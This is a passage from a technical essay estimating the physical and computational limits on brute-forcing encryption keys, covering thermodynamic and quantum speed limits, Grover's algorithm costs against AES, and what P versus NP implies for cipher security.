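The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so an attacker could also wait for the universe to cool. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that intelligent life could think forever on a finite store of energy by running ever more slowly as space grew colder and hibernating between periods of activity. In a key search, each halving of the temperature doubles the number of erasures the attacker can perform with the same energy, which is enough to search a key one bit longer.

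At the rate cosmic expansion is approaching, the temperature of space halves about every 12 billion years. An attacker who had somehow stored the Sun's entire mass as usable energy would have to wait nearly 300 billion years for space to become cold enough for that energy to cover one erasure for each 256-bit key.

Dyson also assumed that the expansion of the universe would keep slowing down. In 1998 astronomers found that it is speeding up, and the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman argued soon afterwards that this defeats his plan. An accelerating universe has a horizon that gives off faint radiation, so the temperature never falls below about 2 × 10^-30 K. In theory, that still allows for another 100 bits of key length. But a machine that cold could hardly get rid of its heat, because the radiation would have a wavelength longer than the distance to the horizon. The energy store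 and the hardware would also have to last until the universe had cooled that far.

### How fast matter can compute

Energy also limits how fast a computer can run, even if the computer wastes none of it. In 1962 the mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann derived a limit from two formulas. A mass m contains energy mc², and quantum theory associates an energy E with a frequency E/h. He concluded that a mass m can process at most mc²/h bits per second, which is 1.4 × 10^50 for each kilogram.

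Critics objected that Bremermann had misread the uncertainty principle. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved a firmer version in the 1990s. They asked how soon a system can reach a state that is fully distinguishable from its present one, as a bit must when it flips from 0 to 1. The proof is short:

1. A quantum state combines parts with definite energies E_n, each with a probability p_n. Over time, each part rotates in phase at a rate proportional to its energy.
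2. The overlap between the state at the start and the state at time t is S = Σ p_n e^(-2πi E_n t/h). The two states are fully distinguishable when S is zero.
3. For any x ≥ 0, cos x ≥ 1 - (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to each term shows that the real part of S is at least 1 - 4Et/h plus 2/π times the imaginary part, where E is the average energy above the lowest possible level.
4. When S is zero, both its parts are zero, so 0 ≥ 1 - 4Et/h. The change therefore takes at least h/4E.

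A system that alternates between two states can reach the full rate of 4E/h changes per second, but one that runs through a long sequence of different states can reach only half that, about 3 × 10^33 per second for each joule. Lloyd uses the full rate and gets 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second for a kilogram of matter, four times Bremermann's figure.

The earlier figures for an Earth-sized computer, about two and a half minutes to try every 256-bit key and 10^72 years for 512 bits, come from Bremermann's limit and assume that each test takes one operation. The 256-bit figure is more exactly 143 seconds, or 36 seconds at Lloyd's rate. With Perlner and Liu's figure of 3 million gates per test, the 143 seconds become about 14 years.

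According to the blog draft *Transcomputational Problems*, Bremermann used his limit to estimate that a computer the size of the Earth, running for the age of the Earth, could process about 10^93 (2^309) bits. He wrote that beyond this point, sheer quantity of data processing would not solve a problem, and "we must look for quality, for refinements, for tricks". For a cipher, such a trick would be a shortcut attack.

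### What a computer at the limit would look like

Lloyd calculated the properties of a computer running at the speed limit, made of one kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre. To use all its energy for computing, the machine would have to convert all its matter into radiation. Its memory, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion, would have a temperature of nearly 600 million kelvins and could store about 10^31 bits.

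Correcting errors would be a serious problem because the machine could remove erroneous bits only by radiating them away through its surface. It could therefore tolerate fewer than one error in every 10^10 operations. Even at that rate, a laptop-sized machine would need a power throughput of 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's total output.

Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter is more useful because it doesn't require turning a planet into a controlled explosion. If every atomic nucleus in a kilogram of matter stored a bit, and the natural forces between nuclei and electrons performed the operations, the kilogram could run about 10^40 operations per second. Nobody knows how to build this machine either. One with the mass of the Earth would take 61,000 years to try every 256-bit key at one operation per test, or more than 180 billion years at 3 million gates per test.

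The speed limit also assumes that each step takes the machine to a fully distinguishable state. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, constructed a theoretical system that simulates any number of gates while passing through only a few such states. It spreads its position in the computation over a wide range of steps, so each state overlaps heavily with the one before. The Margolus-Levitin bound limits how fast the system can change state, but not how many gates it completes. Jordan concludes that energy alone doesn't cap computing speed, and that a cap also requires limits on information density and signal speed. His machine needs more hardware as the computation grows, so trying every 512-bit key would still be infeasible. But the 143 seconds and the 10^72 years are estimates that depend on this plausible assumption, and the theorem alone doesn't guarantee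 them.

### Why the energy and speed limits disagree

Trying every 256-bit key would take at least the energy released by converting the mass of 17 million Suns entirely to energy. The limit on computing speed is much less restrictive, since it would allow a computer with the mass of the Earth to try all the keys in under three minutes.

The Landauer limit applies to energy that the machine turns into heat, whereas the Margolus-Levitin bound applies to energy that it must contain while it runs and can reuse for the next operation. Lloyd compares this reuse to borrowing, because the machine takes energy from a store to operate a gate and returns it afterwards. With one joule of reusable energy, a machine could step through every 128-bit key in 31 hours. A machine that erased one bit per key at room temperature would turn nearly 10^18 joules into heat over the same search.

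Riedinger combines the two in one formula. A machine that erases one bit per key and tries all n-bit keys in time t needs at least

E ≥ 2^n (kT ln 2 + h/4t) + 2n kT ln 2.

The first term in the brackets is the energy used for erasing, the second is the energy the machine must hold to finish on time, and the last part of the formula is the energy used to clear the memory at the start. At 2.7 K, the two terms in the brackets are equal when the whole search lasts about six picoseconds. The erasing term is larger in any longer search, and in the Earth-mass computer's 143-second search it is some 20 trillion times larger.

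The energy limit applies to a machine that erases information with every key, and it depends on the temperature. The speed limit assumes a machine that erases almost nothing, makes almost no errors, and has turned its whole mass into usable energy. If the Earth-mass computer erased one bit per key at 2.7 K, all its mass-energy would be enough to try only 2^213 keys. A real attacker's machine would lie between these extremes, but nobody can say exactly where, because that depends on how reliable a reversible computer can become.

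### The universe as a computer

Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, applied the speed limit to everything there is. Light has had time t to travel since the Big Bang, so the part of the universe that could have taken part in a joint computation has a volume of about c³t³. Multiplying by the density of matter ρ and by c² gives the energy it contains. Dividing by ħ (Planck's constant divided by 2π) gives the operations per second, and multiplying by t gives the total:

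operations ≈ ρ c^5 t^4 / ħ.

Lloyd takes the universe's density as 10^-27 kilograms per cubic metre and its age as 10^10 years, and calculates about 10^120 operations on about 10^90 bits of memory. He leaves out small numerical factors, so the result is accurate only to about an order of magnitude.

Omohundro, who claimed that the universe can't search 500 bits, used 10^122 operations and 10^92 bits, citing Lloyd's 2006 book *Programming the Universe*. Both figures are a hundred times those in Lloyd's paper, but the method is too rough for the difference to matter. Lloyd also gives the number of operations as (t/t_P)², where t is the age of the universe and t_P is the Planck time, 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds. An age of 13.8 billion years gives 6.5 × 10^121 operations.

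There are 3.3 × 10^150 possible 500-bit keys, more than 10^28 times Omohundro's count of operations and more than 10^30 times Lloyd's, so the conclusion holds with either count. A 500-bit key takes up only 84 characters of ordinary text.

Omohundro's figure covers only the past. For the future, Riedinger estimates that all the matter an attacker on Earth could ever use has a mass-energy of 4.6 × 10^69 joules. If all of it computed at the Margolus-Levitin rate for the 100 trillion years until stars are expected to stop forming, it would complete about 2^415 operations, still far short of 2^500. The energy limit is much stricter, allowing only 2^306 erasures with the same energy at the universe's current temperature.

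Part of Omohundro's claim is wrong as worded, because he described the universe as "a massive quantum computer" and quantum search would need only about 2^250 steps to find a 500-bit key, well within Lloyd's count. The 500-bit result holds for machines that try keys one by one. Riedinger derives a separate bound for quantum search, which requires longer keys.

### Light speed and storage

The processors in a key search hardly need to communicate, so the speed of light mainly limits how quickly they can receive the ciphertext and return the answer. Light takes 0.04 seconds to cross the Earth, so an Earth-sized computer can't report a result much faster than that, however quickly it computes.

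The delay matters more for an attacker who needs many stars. Near the Sun, a sphere containing 17 million solar masses would have a radius of more than 1,000 light-years. Sending instructions to the edge and getting an answer back would take over 2,000 years.

In *Ultimate limits to computation*, Jerry Leichter (2009) tried to derive a limit on key length from the speed of light. In an earlier message, which Finney quotes, he guessed that a sphere 100 light-years in radius could perform between 2^128 and 2^256 operations in a century, much closer to the lower figure. If so, brute force would fail against keys not much longer than 128 bits. He called this a very rough estimate, which he made by starting from about 10^123 operations for the whole universe and scaling down by the cube of the time.

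The rule Leichter describes gives a very different answer. The universe is about 138 million centuries old. Dividing 10^123 by the cube of 138 million gives 4 × 10^98, or 2^327, which is more than enough to try every 256-bit key in a century. The speed of light therefore protects keys much less than he thought.

Plain brute force needs little storage, because a processor has to hold only the key it is testing and a little working data. Storage does limit attackers who prepare tables in advance, as in Hellman's method. For a 256-bit key, balanced tables would hold about 2^171 chains. At one atom per bit, storing them would take slightly more atoms than Jupiter contains.

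The table compares four key lengths with the main limits, counting one erasure or one operation per key. Testing a real key takes thousands or millions of operations or erasures, which is equivalent to adding roughly 14 to 22 bits to the key.

| Key length | Energy at 2.7 K, erasing one bit per key | Earth-mass computer of ordinary matter | Earth-mass computer at Bremermann's limit | All operations in the universe so far (10^120) |
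|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 9 × 10^15 J (2.5 terawatt-hours) | under a second | under a second | enough |
| 192 bits | 1.6 × 10^35 J (14 years of the Sun's output) | under a second | under a second | enough |
| 256 bits | 3 × 10^54 J (the mass-energy of 17 million Suns) | 61,000 years | 143 seconds | enough, nearly 10^43 times over |
| 512 bits | 3.5 × 10^131 J (nearly 10^62 times Riedinger's total for all reachable matter) | 7 × 10^81 years | 5 × 10^71 years | enough for one key in 10^34 |

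## Quantum search and the key lengths it calls for

In 1996 the computer scientist Lov Grover found a way for a quantum computer to search 2^n keys in roughly 2^(n/2) steps. For a 128-bit key, that cuts 3.4 × 10^38 trials to about 1.4 × 10^19. But 2^64 quantum steps are much harder to carry out than 2^64 ordinary ones, mainly because an attacker can't divide them efficiently among many machines. Many people have mistakenly concluded that quantum computers will halve the strength of every symmetric key, leaving AES-128 with only 64 bits of security. If that were true, Ars Technica points out, the Bitcoin network's resources could find an AES-128 key in less than a second.

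### How Grover's algorithm finds a key

A quantum bit, or qubit, can hold a combination of 0 and 1, called a superposition, and n qubits can hold a superposition of all 2^n n-bit keys. Each key has an amplitude, which for this purpose is a positive or negative number. Reading the qubits gives one key and destroys the superposition. The probability of getting a particular key is the square of its amplitude.

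Superposition alone doesn't help the attacker. Someone who tested all the keys in superposition and then read the qubits would get a random key, which is no better than guessing. Grover's algorithm first makes the amplitude of the right key grow:

1. Give each of the N = 2^n keys the same amplitude, 1/√N.
2. Mark the right key. The machine encrypts the known plaintext under the superposed keys, compares the result with the real ciphertext, and flips the sign of the amplitude of the key that matches. It then runs the encryption backwards to clear its working memory, because leftover data would stop the amplitudes from combining properly.
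3. Amplify. Replace each amplitude a by 2m - a, where m is the average of all the amplitudes. The marked key was below the average and ends up well above it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about (π/4)√N times, then read the qubits.

Researchers call the circuit that marks the key the oracle.

If the right value of a two-bit key is 10, the four possible keys 00, 01, 10 and 11 each start with an amplitude of 1/2. Marking changes the amplitude of 10 to -1/2, so the average becomes (1/2 + 1/2 - 1/2 + 1/2)/4 = 1/4. Amplifying subtracts each amplitude from twice the average, which turns each 1/2 into 2 × 1/4 - 1/2 = 0 and the -1/2 into 2 × 1/4 + 1/2 = 1. The attacker then reads 10 with certainty after one round, while an ordinary computer that tests one key has a one-in-four chance of picking the right one.

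Larger searches take more rounds, and the attacker has to stop at the right moment. With a three-bit key, the same arithmetic gives:

| Rounds | Amplitude of the right key | Amplitude of each wrong key | Chance of reading the right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.354 | 0.354 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 0.884 | 0.177 | 78.1% |
| 2 | 0.972 | -0.088 | 94.5% |
| 3 | 0.575 | -0.309 | 33.0% |

Each round rotates the state by a fixed angle, and the third round carries it past the right key. Zalka's 1997 paper *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal* gives the chance of success after T rounds as exactly sin²((T + 1/2)φ), where φ is about 2/√N when N is large. For a 128-bit key, the chance peaks after 1.4 × 10^19 rounds.

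### Why no quantum search does better

After k rounds, as long as k is small, the right key has an amplitude of about 2k/√N and therefore a probability of about 4k²/N. An ordinary search has a k/N probability of finding the key after k trials. The quantum advantage comes from the probability growing with k² instead of k.

Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues proved in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* (1996) that no quantum algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Their theorem covers machines that can learn about the answer only by querying a black box. If the box's contents are random, a quantum machine whose running time grows more slowly than 2^(n/2) cannot reliably solve the search problem. They established this limit before Grover found the algorithm that reaches it, according to *An information-theoretic analysis of Grover's algorithm*.

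Zalka gives a version of the proof that runs roughly as follows:

1. Run the same program with two different boxes, one that rejects every key and one that accepts only the key y. The program can identify y only if the two runs end in clearly different states.
2. Each query can push the two states apart by at most twice the amplitude with which the program queries y.
3. The program has to work for every possible y. But the squares of the amplitudes in a query add up to 1, so it cannot give every key a large amplitude.
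4. After T queries, the squared distances between the two runs, added up over all N choices of y, come to at most 4T². To find the key with certainty, the program needs a total of about 2N. T must therefore be at least √(N/2), or 0.71√N.

Grover's algorithm takes 0.79√N queries. Zalka tightened an earlier argument to show that no algorithm has a better chance of success with the same number of queries.

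The theorem applies to "unstructured" search, where an attacker has no better method than evaluating the function on one candidate after another. The full design of AES is public, so it is not a black box, and Bennett and colleagues stressed that their result rules out only black-box methods. *A typology of quantum algorithms* (2024) cautions more generally that counting queries ignores any simplification that a specific oracle's structure allows. Shor's algorithm, which breaks RSA, exploits this kind of structure.

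Some symmetric designs also have structure that a quantum computer can use. *Quantum Attacks on AES* (Jaques, 2024) mentions attacks that find a hidden period in a simple type of cipher called Even-Mansour, as well as quantum versions of the standard methods of cryptanalysis. Without such structure, an attacker can beat Grover's algorithm only by solving an easier problem. The preprint *Asymptotic bounds on quantum partial search algorithm and its applications* (2026) studies one such problem, which is to find only which block of the list contains the answer. In a key search, that could mean learning just the first few bits of the key.

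### Why splitting the search wastes the advantage

An attacker can split an ordinary search among any number of machines without adding to the total work. Each round of Grover's algorithm needs the output of the previous round, so the attacker can't divide the rounds among machines and can only give each machine its own share of the keys.

If S machines split the search, each searches N/S keys in about √(N/S) rounds. The time therefore falls only by a factor of √S, and the total work rises by the same factor. In an example from Valsorda, 65,536 quantum computers search for a 128-bit key. Each runs 2^56 rounds instead of 2^64, so the search finishes only 256 times sooner, and the total rises to 2^72 rounds.

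Zalka proved that there is no better way to divide the work, even if the machines share entangled states. An attacker needs a million times as many machines to finish a thousand times sooner.

The attacker also can't save partial progress. An ordinary search can stop for repairs and resume from its last key, but a quantum search has to preserve its superposition throughout any pause or start over.

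### Building AES as a quantum circuit

To run Grover's algorithm against AES, an attacker needs a quantum circuit that computes AES reversibly. In 2016 Grassl and colleagues published detailed designs for such circuits. Their attack on AES-128 needs 2,953 qubits and about 2^86 gates. Jaques calls it "completely incorrect" to conclude from these figures that AES-128 will soon be broken. He shows that the mistake is easy to make, because companies already talk about machines with thousands of qubits, and the Bitcoin network, at 2^69 hashes per second, computes 2^86 hashes in 36 hours.

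Such designs use logical qubits, which hold their state almost perfectly. Physical qubits are noisy, so engineers have to build each logical qubit from hundreds or thousands of them and correct errors continually. Running 2^86 gates one after another would also take far longer than a human lifetime.

When NIST asked for new encryption standards in 2016, it suggested judging quantum attacks under a cap on circuit depth, the number of steps that have to happen one after another. It offered three caps:

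- 2^40 steps, roughly what the quantum designs of the time could run in a year.
- 2^64 steps, roughly what an ordinary computer could run in ten years.
- 2^96 steps, roughly what qubits the size of atoms, exchanging signals at the speed of light, could run in a thousand years.

A cap on circuit depth forces the attacker to split the search among machines, and that changes which circuits are best. Halving the depth of the AES circuit then cuts the number of machines by a factor of four. The 2016 design by Grassl and colleagues used fewer qubits but a deeper circuit, computing AES-128 in 110,799 steps on 984 logical qubits. *Quantum Analysis of AES* (2022), by Jang and colleagues, presents circuits more than 97% shallower than those in an influential 2020 paper. One of them computes AES-128 in 731 steps on 3,428 logical qubits.

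Two researchers at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre used these circuits to estimate how many machines an attack would need (D. and C., 2024, *On the practical cost of Grover for AES key recovery*). They assumed that each step takes 200 nanoseconds, about five times faster than a 2022 demonstration by Google.

| Depth cap | Running time | Machines for AES-128 | Machines for AES-256 |
|---|---|---|---|
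| 2^40 | 2.5 days | 9 × 10^19 | 6 × 10^58 |
| 2^48 | 1.8 years | 1.4 × 10^15 | 9 × 10^53 |
| 2^56 | 457 years | 2 × 10^10 | 1.4 × 10^49 |
| 2^64 | 117,000 years | 320,000 | 2 × 10^44 |

A single machine with no cap would need about 69 million years to find an AES-128 key.

Error correction adds to the computation the attack needs. With the 2^48 cap and one physical error in every 10,000 operations, D. and C. estimate that attacking AES-128 takes about 2^121 error-correction cycles. They conclude that Grover's algorithm has limited practical impact even on AES-128, at least with existing techniques and plausible near-term hardware.

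For the 2^40 cap, Jaques counts 2^80 logical qubits and at least 2^136 physical operations, compared with 2^143 operations for an ordinary search. If each qubit were two microns wide, 2^80 of them would cover about an eighth of the Moon, not all of it as he says. But at his error-correction settings, each logical qubit consists of about 2,600 physical ones, so the physical qubits would cover more than 300 Moons.

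He also estimates that this attack would take at least 2^55 joules, a year's output from a nuclear power station, because error correction erases information, which gives off heat. If each of the 2^136 operations erases one bit, that figure implies a machine running at about 0.04 kelvins. Pumping the heat out to room temperature would raise the minimum to 2.5 × 10^20 joules, about 7,000 times as much.

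None of these counts is final. Jaques notes that the published circuits use gates suited to the surface code, one method of error correction, but leave out much of the resources it requires. If engineers adopt a different method, the designers will have optimised for the wrong gates.

### Valsorda's case for AES-128

Valsorda argues that quantum computers don't make it necessary to replace AES-128. His estimate deliberately favours the attacker by assuming that a logical gate takes one microsecond, at the fast end of published estimates, and that the machines run for ten years without a failure. That allows about 2^48 gates in sequence.

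He takes the AES circuit from a 2025 paper by Liao and Luo. It uses 724 logical qubits and has a depth of 232, counting only the slowest type of gate. With x machines, the search has to satisfy

(π/4) × √(2^128/x) × 232 = 2^48.

This gives x = 2^47, so the attacker needs 140 trillion quantum computers of 724 logical qubits each, all running for ten years.

His estimate of "hundreds of thousands of years" for a single machine is too low for his own assumptions. It would be right if each round used one gate, but with 232 gates per round the search takes about 107 million years.

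Better circuits are unlikely to change the conclusion. The depth and width of the AES circuit account for only about 17 of the 104.5 bits in his estimate of the total work, and researchers have reduced that total by about 7.5 bits in a decade.

Quantum search still has an advantage in this scenario. An attacker using the processors in Valsorda's other example, which test a key every five nanoseconds, would need about 5 × 10^21 of them to try every 128-bit key in ten years. Each quantum computer therefore replaces about 38 million processors. The quantum attack would be cheaper only if a machine with 724 logical qubits, which nobody has built, cost less than those 38 million processors.

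The estimate is most sensitive to gate speed, because the number of machines needed is inversely proportional to the square of that speed. If a gate took a nanosecond instead of a microsecond, 140 million machines would be enough. If it took a tenth of a picosecond, one or two would be. Valsorda's engineering forecast is well grounded, but a superintelligent adversary might build much faster hardware than people can.

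### Riedinger's energy floor

Riedinger asks how fast a quantum search could run if only the laws of physics limited the hardware. He imagines a closed machine that contains its own battery and all its control equipment, so that no energy goes uncounted. To find an n-bit key with probability P in time t, he argues, the machine needs an energy of at least

W ≥ (ħ/t) × √(2^n P - 1).

The equal superposition of all keys overlaps with the right key by only 1/√(2^n). In his model, amplitude can flow from the superposition to the right key no faster than W/ħ times this overlap, so after time t the right key has an amplitude of at most about Wt/(ħ√(2^n)). Squaring this amplitude gives the probability of finding the key, and solving for W gives the bound.

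Riedinger also describes a search that comes close to the bound. Grover's algorithm alternates between marking and amplifying, and each switch needs a control signal, which takes energy. In what Riedinger calls a ballistic search, both processes act continuously, without control signals. The state swings from the superposition to the right key like a pendulum. With the same energy, this search finds the key π times faster than the version with gates. It matches the bound when P is small, but needs π/2 times as much energy as the bound to find the key with certainty.

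According to Riedinger, a 6.5-kilowatt supply would be enough to find a 128-bit key in less than a nanosecond. The calculation is short:

1. To succeed with certainty, the ballistic search needs Wt = (π/2) × ħ × 2^64, which is 3.1 × 10^-15 joule-seconds.
2. In time t, the supply delivers W = 6,500t joules, so 6,500t² = 3.1 × 10^-15.
3. This gives t = 0.69 nanoseconds, and the search uses 4.5 microjoules.

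The same method gives 0.03 seconds for a 256-bit key with a 65-megawatt supply, in line with his figure of less than 0.1 seconds.

Riedinger then works out how long a key has to be to keep the attacker's chance of success low:

| Attacker's energy | Time | Chance of success | Key length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65-megawatt data centre | 5 years | 1% | 394 bits |
| All the Sun's remaining output | 5 billion years | 3 × 10^-11 | 667 bits |
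| All matter an attacker on Earth could ever use | 100 trillion years | 10^-12 | 872 bits |

He concludes that doubling the key length is not enough, and that keys must be roughly three times as long to be as secure against quantum computers as 128-bit and 256-bit keys are against ordinary ones. But this compares an ordinary computer that erases a bit for every key it tries with a quantum computer that erases almost nothing. If the ordinary computer were perfectly reversible too, only the speed limit in his formula would apply, and the data centre would have a 1% chance of finding a 199-bit key in five years. Doubling 199 gives 398, almost the same as his 394. The extra length therefore comes mostly from reversibility, and the quantum speedup is still a square root.

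Physicists also disagree about whether energy alone limits computation. Riedinger cites Jordan's claim that a theoretical machine could run any number of gates on arbitrarily little energy. Riedinger says his bound still holds for quantum search, but he doesn't analyse Jordan's machine. His proof assumes a particular form for the search, and it isn't clear whether it covers a machine with Jordan's kind of internal clock. If Jordan is right, the minimum energy may be lower than 4.5 microjoules, and only limits on hardware and signal speed would stop the attacker. Since the bound comes from a preprint, it is safer to treat the key lengths as rough guides.

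### Could anyone build the oracle?

All of Riedinger's figures assume that the attacker has a suitable oracle. *From Schrödinger's Equation to the Quantum Search Algorithm* states the same assumption for Grover's algorithm, which works only if the machine can invert the amplitude of only the right answer.

The assumption is safe for a gate-based search, because AES is an explicit sequence of operations and any such sequence can run reversibly. The circuits described above are designs for oracles, and nobody doubts that a large enough quantum computer could run them.

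The ballistic search instead needs an oracle that is a physical system in which the right key has a different energy from all the wrong ones. In the 128-bit example, the difference has to be the full 4.5 microjoules, or 28 trillion electronvolts, which is about twice the energy of a collision in the Large Hadron Collider. It has to appear only when the qubits hold the right key. The builder doesn't know that key, so the system must somehow evaluate AES to produce the difference. Riedinger gives no design for such a system, and there may not be one.

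A machine that runs AES as a circuit can't reach his speeds either. To find a 128-bit key in 0.69 nanoseconds, it would have to complete each round of Grover's algorithm in 5 × 10^-29 seconds. Light travels about a hundred-thousandth of the width of a proton in that time, so no signal could cross an atom. To find a 256-bit key in 0.03 seconds, the circuit that D. and C. use would have to take each step in about 10^-43 seconds, or about twice the Planck time.

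Riedinger acknowledges that real oracles are more complex and need more energy, but counting that energy changes his results only modestly. With 232 steps per round, the 394 bits drop to about 375, or to about 356 if each of the 724 qubits also needs its own share of energy. The speed of light matters far more, because signal delays set a minimum time for running an AES oracle. *Is Quantum Search Practical?* warns that a slow enough oracle can make Grover's algorithm nearly as slow as an ordinary search.

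He also assumes that the machine makes no errors, because no law of physics sets a minimum error rate. At room temperature, the 4.5 microjoules would be enough energy for about 1.6 × 10^15 corrections. The search on AES-128 involves about 7 × 10^25 qubit steps, so the machine could make at most one error in every 50 billion steps. Current physical qubits make roughly one error in every 1,000 to 10,000 operations.

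### What lies between the estimate and the floor

Valsorda and Riedinger are answering different questions. Valsorda sees no reason to lengthen 128-bit keys, given what engineers could plausibly build. Riedinger thinks that even 256 bits could be too short, but he considers only the limits set by energy. He acknowledges that building such a machine may be hard, and claims only that power consumption doesn't rule it out.

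For an attacker limited only by physics, NIST's cap of 2^96 steps is a more useful guide than either. The cap is based on atom-sized qubits that exchange signals at the speed of light, or one step every 4 × 10^-19 seconds. The table combines that speed with the circuits and machine counts from D. and C.

| Assumption | 128-bit key | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| One gate per microsecond (Valsorda) | 1.4 × 10^14 machines for ten years | about 10^53 machines for ten years |
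| Atom-sized qubits, signals at light speed (D. and C.) | one machine for 72 minutes | 1.2 × 10^25 machines for a thousand years |
| Energy floor, ideal oracle (Riedinger) | 0.69 nanoseconds at 6.5 kilowatts | 0.03 seconds at 65 megawatts |

AES-128's safety from quantum search, like its safety from ordinary computers, depends on engineering. Jaques says of the hardware behind the 2^96 cap, "This will never be built". He may well be right, but one such machine, with fewer than 7,000 logical qubits, would find an AES-128 key in little more than an hour.

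AES-256 is much harder to break. With one physical error in a million operations, D. and C. estimate that the thousand-year attack would need 2^117 physical qubits. Even if each qubit were a single carbon atom, they would weigh more than three million tonnes. If every error-correction cycle erased one bit, the machines would give off as much heat as about 60 Suns, even at 2.7 K. Machines built from qubits with far fewer errors would give off less heat, and neither NIST's cap nor Riedinger's bound limits how low the error rate could go.

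## What P versus NP says about encryption

Limits on how many keys an attacker can test don't protect anyone if the attacker can find the key without testing many. Some shortcuts would exploit a flaw in one cipher. There could also be a general method that finds the key to any cipher and solves thousands of unrelated puzzles and planning problems. Whether such a method exists depends on P versus NP, an open question in computer science.

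An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. P is the set of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the set of yes-or-no problems in which every yes answer has a short piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A completed sudoku grid, for instance, is easy to check even if it took hours to find. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

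### Finding a key is an NP problem

Anyone who has some known plaintext and its ciphertext can quickly check a candidate key. Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In?* makes the same point about decrypted messages to explain why decryption is in NP. Finding a key can be restated as the yes-or-no problem of whether any key that begins with certain bits turns the plaintext into the ciphertext. Such a key is itself the evidence for a "yes" answer.

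If P = NP, an attacker could answer such questions in polynomial time and recover a 256-bit key as follows:

1. Take three blocks of known plaintext with their ciphertext, which is enough to single out one key.
2. Ask whether a matching key begins with 0. If so, the first bit is 0, and otherwise it is 1.
3. Keep that bit and ask the same question about the second.
4. Continue until all 256 bits are known.

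Each answer rules out half of the remaining keys. Brute force provides no such feedback, because a key with 255 correct bits produces the same kind of gibberish as one with none.

The attacker's algorithm wouldn't have to be specific to ciphers. As *Completeness classes in algebraic complexity theory* (2024) recounts, Stephen Cook showed in 1971 that a fast algorithm for one NP problem, satisfiability, would give a fast algorithm for every other problem in NP. Researchers call NP problems with this property NP-complete. In the standard version of satisfiability, 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy every condition on a list. Each condition offers three alternatives, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true".

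An attacker can express key recovery as 3-SAT by writing AES as a circuit of logic gates. Every key bit and every gate output becomes a variable, and three or four conditions per gate force its output to be correct. Three blocks of AES-256 require roughly 100,000 variables.

### What a polynomial-time attack would cost

A polynomial-time attack can still take a long time. The table compares brute force with attacks whose running time is a fixed power of the key length n. The last column gives the key length at which each attack would take 2^256 steps.

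| Running time | 256-bit key | 512-bit key | Key length for 2^256 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| n^3 | 2^24 | 2^27 | 5 × 10^25 bits |
| n^10 | 2^80 | 2^90 | 51 million bits |
| n^16 | 2^128 | 2^144 | 65,536 bits |
| 2^n (brute force) | 2^256 | 2^512 | 256 bits |

Doubling the length of a 256-bit key multiplies the attacker's work by 2^10 in the second row and by 2^16 in the third, but it multiplies the work of brute force by 2^256. At the Bitcoin network's rate of 2^95 trials a year, 2^80 steps would take 16 minutes, and 2^128 steps would take 8.6 billion years. An n^16 attack would therefore leave AES-256 about as strong as AES-128 is against brute force.

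Longer keys could still help against attacks with the larger exponents. A 65,536-bit key takes up only eight kilobytes, and a 51-million-bit key about six megabytes. Both would make encryption slower, but a computer could store them. Against an n^3 attack, a defender would need a key that takes up trillions of terabytes.

These figures assume that the running time depends only on the length of the key, but a general 3-SAT algorithm would have to work on all 100,000 variables. If its running time grew as the tenth power of the number of variables, it would need 10^50 steps, or about 2^166. If it grew as the cube, it would need only 10^15. The running time could also include a huge constant factor, which the definition of polynomial time ignores.

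A proof that P = NP might not come with an efficient algorithm. In that case, an attacker could use a method Leonid Levin described in 1973. It runs every possible program side by side, gives shorter programs more of the time, and checks each output against the known plaintext. If some program of L bits finds keys quickly, Levin's method also finds them, but takes roughly 2^L times as long. For a program of only 1,000 bits, that factor is 2^1000, so the method would take far longer than trying all 2^256 possible 256-bit keys.

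*AI's assault on the impossible* (Axios, 2026) quotes Nicky Mouha, a former NIST cryptographer, who expects that if P = NP, "almost all cryptography would become theoretically breakable, though not necessarily broken in practice". The one-time pad would remain secure even with a fast algorithm for NP-complete problems.

### Why P ≠ NP would not make a cipher safe

A proof of P ≠ NP would not guarantee that good ciphers are secure. P ≠ NP concerns the hardest inputs to a problem, which may be rare, but a cipher needs almost every key to be hard to find.

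A cipher built on an NP-complete problem can still be insecure. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published an early public-key cipher based on the problem of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. That problem is NP-complete, but the cipher's lists had a special structure, and in 1982 Adi Shamir found a polynomial-time attack that works whether or not P equals NP.

P ≠ NP is also a statement about growth as inputs get longer without limit, whereas AES-256 has one key length. In this theory, the time needed to try all 2^256 keys is just a constant. A proof would rule out polynomial-time algorithms for NP-complete problems, but an attack can be slower than that in the long run and still be fast at 256 bits:

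- A running time of n^(log₂ n) eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. At n = 256 it is 256^8, or 2^64 steps.
- A running time of 2^√n eventually grows faster still. At n = 256 it is 2^16, or 65,536 steps.

To guarantee that AES is safe, someone would have to prove a lower bound for AES itself, meaning a minimum amount of work for any attack. Nobody has proved one that comes anywhere near the cost of brute force. In an online exchange in 2022, the mathematician John Baez suggested that such bounds might be impossible to prove even in principle. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein (2022) replied that for AES-128 a proof of the minimum cost certainly exists, because a finite check would produce it:

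1. Let T be the cost of trying every key, and count a program's length as part of its cost.
2. Only finitely many programs cost T or less.
3. Run each one on every sequence of random coin flips that it could use within that cost, and calculate exactly how often it succeeds.
4. Write out the results as a proof.

The number of programs to check has about 10^38 digits, while Lloyd's estimate of how many operations the universe has ever performed has 121 digits. Bernstein added that nobody knows whether a usefully short proof exists. The check would also find the minimum computation needed to break AES, which might be much less than brute force requires.

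### One-way functions and five possible worlds

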